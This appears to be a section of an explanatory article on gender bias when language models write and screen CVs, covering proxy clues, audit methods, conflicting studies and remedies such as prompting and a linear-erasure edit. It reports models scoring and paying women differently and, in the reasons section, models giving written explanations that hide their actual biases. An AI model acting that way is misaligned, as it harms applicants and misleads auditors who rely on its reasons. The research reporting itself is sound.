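|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.98 |

Hobbies were added last, when the other entries had already revealed most applicants' gender, so the table does not rank the entries by strength. People could also infer gender from these clues, and a group of 32 volunteers achieved an F1 of 0.96 with all the entries.

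Results would differ on real CVs, because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical entries and kept everything else identical. Deleting the added section from their CVs removes every clue to gender, but deleting hobbies from the real CVs that Parasurama and Sedoc studied made almost no difference.

Tan and colleagues then tested 18 models to see whether the entries also affected applicants' outcomes. In one task, each model scored each CV separately. All 41 versions for a job should have tied for the highest score, but on average a group had a version among the top scorers in only about 30% of jobs. CVs with male-typed entries ranked above those with female-typed entries in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places out of eight.

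A difference of one place is small. For the average model, the best and worst of the eight groups were only about six percentage points apart in how often they reached the top score. If the groups were evenly spaced, neighbouring groups would differ by about one point.

The other task used the same models and CVs, but the models compared each CV that had the extra section with the original that did not. Male-typed CVs still ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian applicants, but the gap reversed among Malay and Indian applicants.

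The entries may also affect the rankings for reasons other than gender. A robotics club suggests an interest in technology, which an employer could reasonably value. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, which would be surprising if the models favoured robotics only for technical work. But a model could treat a robotics club as a sign of general ability in any job. Their more decisive test, in which the CVs differed only in the languages listed, concerned ethnicity. In Tschantz's terms, the study shows that the entries have capacity for gender and that the models use them, but not that the models use them because they reveal gender.

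### Language models that write the CV

Many applicants now use a language model to write or improve their CVs. If the model knows the applicant's name, it can add clues to gender that the applicant never supplied. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) measured this in German in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, 20 of them women's. Five models from the ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen families wrote a CV for every combination. Since every profile appeared with every name, any consistent difference between the women's and men's CVs had to come from the model.

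The researchers then removed names and contact details and neutralised gendered nouns. "Beraterin", a female consultant, became "Berater", and the words for salesman and saleswoman both became "Kauf-mann/-frau". A simple word-based classifier could still tell the women's CVs from the men's, with an AUC of up to 0.915 on profiles it had not seen in training.

The remaining clues were mostly choices between neutral words with similar meanings. Merging "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau", the male and female words for a specialist, hides the person's gender. But if the model writes "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a skilled worker, more often for one gender, that word becomes a clue. In one model's CVs, the word "Sport" was a clue that the person was a man. A list of gendered words would probably not include "Fachkraft" or "Sport".

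This is evidence of leakage, not of unequal treatment, because Leininger and colleagues did not ask a model to choose between the applicants. They also trained their classifier on nearly a thousand CVs labelled by gender. A screening model without such training might not associate "Fachkraft" with either gender, or might give the word no weight.

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, examined both the writing and the scoring. Elass (2024) had registered the plan in advance as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The researchers told a model that the job seeker was a woman in some requests and a man in others, and they also made requests that gave no gender.

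Six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, according to Antipov's Russian news report *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026). The women's CVs put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the gender each CV was written for 81% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) rightly points out that this figure applies to the experimental texts and does not show how easily an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

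The models then scored women's applications about 2.7% lower than men's in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where women hold more than 80%. As a result, the average gap across all occupations was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), concludes that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

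Small differences in scores matter most near a cut-off. In a simulated hiring process, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening in the most male-dominated occupations. The models also recommended 1.6% less pay for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000, when the request stated the applicant's gender.

The 2.7% gap came partly from the stated gender and partly from the wording the models had chosen for women and men. The models scored the same CV differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. Anonymising a CV removes that effect but not the effect of the wording, so the 2.7% figure probably overstates the gap for anonymised CVs in the same occupations.

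A chatbot may also respond to the way an applicant writes. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers found chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. If the same happens when a chatbot drafts a CV, a woman could receive a weaker draft without mentioning her gender. The effect may be smaller, though, because CVs follow stricter conventions than chat replies.

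### Name-swap and marker-swap tests

Auditors usually test for gender bias with a name-swap test, in which they submit the same CV with a woman's name and with a man's name. Names also suggest age, class and ethnicity, so careful auditors use many of them. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a study that combined each of 550 CVs with 80 names. In a marker-swap test, like the one in Singapore, auditors leave the name out and change hobbies or other details that suggest gender.

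A name-swap test can miss a proxy effect that a marker-swap test detects. Suppose the company in the rugby example leaves names on the CVs but its model ignores them. Swapping the names would show no gap, even though men still average 3.8 points more than women. A marker-swap test would find the problem, because adding rugby to a CV raises its score by 10.5 points.

A name-swap test can also suggest that a model favours women when it would score them lower than men on anonymised CVs. Imagine a model that adds 2 points for a woman's name and deducts 3 points for hobbies typical of women. A name-swap test would detect only the 2 extra points. A woman with those hobbies scores 1 point less than an equally qualified man without them. Anonymising the CVs removes her extra points but not the deduction, so the gap grows to 3 points.

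Developers may have trained models to be careful when an applicant's gender is obvious, which would affect how they respond to names more than to hobbies. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that passed explicit fairness tests still showed bias in indirect tests. Even two explicit signals of gender can give different results. When the PNAS researchers indicated gender by name instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

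For anonymised CVs, the marker-swap test is more relevant than a name swap, because the model never receives the name. It is also harder to interpret, because changing a hobby, unlike changing a name, may alter the skills the CV shows. The result also depends on which markers the auditor chooses, and stereotypical ones will tend to produce larger gaps than the details on most real CVs.

### Do language models favour men or women?

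Several large studies have found that language models favour women. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models by giving them a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped, so neither gender had better qualifications overall. All the models chose the women more often. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) with about 361,000 invented CVs, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

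*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models accepted otherwise identical male and female candidates. Ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points, and two showed no clear difference. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, favoured men, by 1.9 points.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found the reverse. They took 332,044 real job adverts and asked several mid-sized open-source models whether to call back a man or an equally qualified woman. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Women's share of callbacks ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across the models.

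The mix of occupations explains some of the disagreement. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models recommended women less often for male-dominated jobs and more often for jobs associated with women, much like the models in the PNAS study. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same pattern with over 14,000 invented Mexican CVs. Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when the researchers presented them as men, and men applying to be nurses scored higher when presented as women. The same model could therefore appear biased against women in a study with many male-dominated jobs and against men in a study with more nursing and teaching jobs. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) broke their results down by industry and found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

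Occupation cannot be the whole explanation, because Rozado's models favoured women across a wide range of professions. Another likely cause is post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found a slight preference for women and hypothesised that it came from developers' attempts to correct bias. The change from GPT-3.5-turbo to later models fits this hypothesis, as does the older finding in *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that GPT-3.5 gave women less work experience when it wrote CVs.

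The PNAS project may show a similar change over time. In an early summary, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) wrote that models discriminated against women, but the published study, which used newer models, found almost no average gap in screening scores. The experiments may also have differed in other ways, so this only weakly supports the post-training explanation.

A preference that looks negligible when a model scores CVs can look overwhelming when it chooses between them. If a model consistently rates women half a point higher out of 100, it will choose the woman every time it has to pick between a man and a woman who are otherwise equal. The models Rozado tested favoured women only very slightly when they rated each CV separately. The choices still matter, because an employer might use a model to choose between finalists.

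When models compare CVs, they may also favour whichever comes first. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that the order of candidates can influence a model's decision. An auditor can cancel this out by presenting each pair in both orders, as Tan and colleagues did. An employer that compares each pair only once would leave the choice partly to chance.

Published averages don't show which gender an employer's own system favours, because this may change with the model, the job, the wording of the request and the way the CV signals gender. The employer would need to test the combination it uses, separately for each type of job.

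### Asking the model to be fair

Instructing the models to ignore gender, the simplest remedy, changed almost nothing in the PNAS study. Telling them to favour women overcorrected, raising women's scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, even where women already scored higher than men. This increase was over seven times the gap in the most male-dominated occupations, which was only 2.7%.

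Anti-bias instructions can look more effective in a simple test than they are in practice. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that they stopped working reliably when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the best candidates. Differences in interview rates between groups then reached 12%, and where a gender gap appeared, it favoured women. Employers should therefore test an instruction with the full text they send to the model.

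Asking models for reasons is not a reliable remedy either. Tan and colleagues asked the models to explain each decision in two or three sentences before giving a verdict or score. The average difference between the best and worst groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring task. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant tendency in either direction.

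The reasons a model gives are also poor evidence of how it reached its decision. A model can justify one version's low score by citing a skill that every version of the CV lacks. Karvonen and Marks found that models' written reasoning could show no sign of their biases. An auditor will learn more from comparing the scores for two versions of a CV than from comparing the explanations.

### Rewriting the CV

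An employer could instead have a language model rewrite every CV in a uniform style before another model scores it. The employer should remove the name before the rewrite. The German experiment shows that a model given the name may choose different words for women and men, and those words remain if the name is deleted afterwards.

If the rewriting model receives no information about the applicant beyond the CV, its version cannot contain more information about gender than the original, but it could make that information easier to use. For example, the model might infer from a few faint clues that the applicant is a woman and then describe her as supportive and friendly. An auditor should therefore run a gender classifier on both the original and rewritten CVs.

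In the PNAS study, giving the models more information about applicants' education and experience reduced the differences between the CVs they wrote for women and men, perhaps because the models had less to make up. Their scoring of the finished CVs was still biased.

Removing names is still worthwhile where a model reacts to them. The Manhattan Institute's researchers found that masking demographic information can reduce unfair treatment, but they still recommend comparing outcomes between groups. If the screening model penalises gendered hobbies or phrases left in the CVs, only that comparison, or a test that swaps them for ones associated with another gender, will reveal it.

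### Editing the model

Some remedies change the model itself, aiming to stop it from using gender whatever the text contains. A company that trains its own recruitment model can reduce the gender information available during training, as Peña, Fierrez and colleagues propose. Karvonen and Marks developed a method for models that have already been trained. They used the average difference between a model's internal representations of texts that indicated a man and texts that indicated a woman to find a gender direction. While the model processes a CV, their edit moves the model's representation of it to a neutral point along that direction. This is a form of linear erasure, applied each time the model runs.

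The researchers derived the directions from a simple artificial dataset, but the edit also worked in realistic hiring tests. Differences in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, and the models largely kept their performance on other tasks. This is the most promising result for any of these remedies, since written instructions had failed in the same tests. But the edit requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet would have to ask the developer to make it.

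Like other linear methods, the edit can miss combinations of features. It also cannot correct a preference that does not depend on gender. Neutralising the gender direction should help if a model marks down baking because it infers that the applicant is a woman. But if the model scores baking lower than building computers whatever gender it infers, the lower score will remain, and women will still receive it more often.

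The same edit could help to explain the advantage of male-typed entries in the Singapore experiment. A researcher could score those CVs with an open model before and after neutralising gender. If the advantage disappeared, that would be good evidence that the model had been using the entries as proxies for gender. If it remained, either the edit had missed some of the gender information or the model scored the activities themselves more highly.
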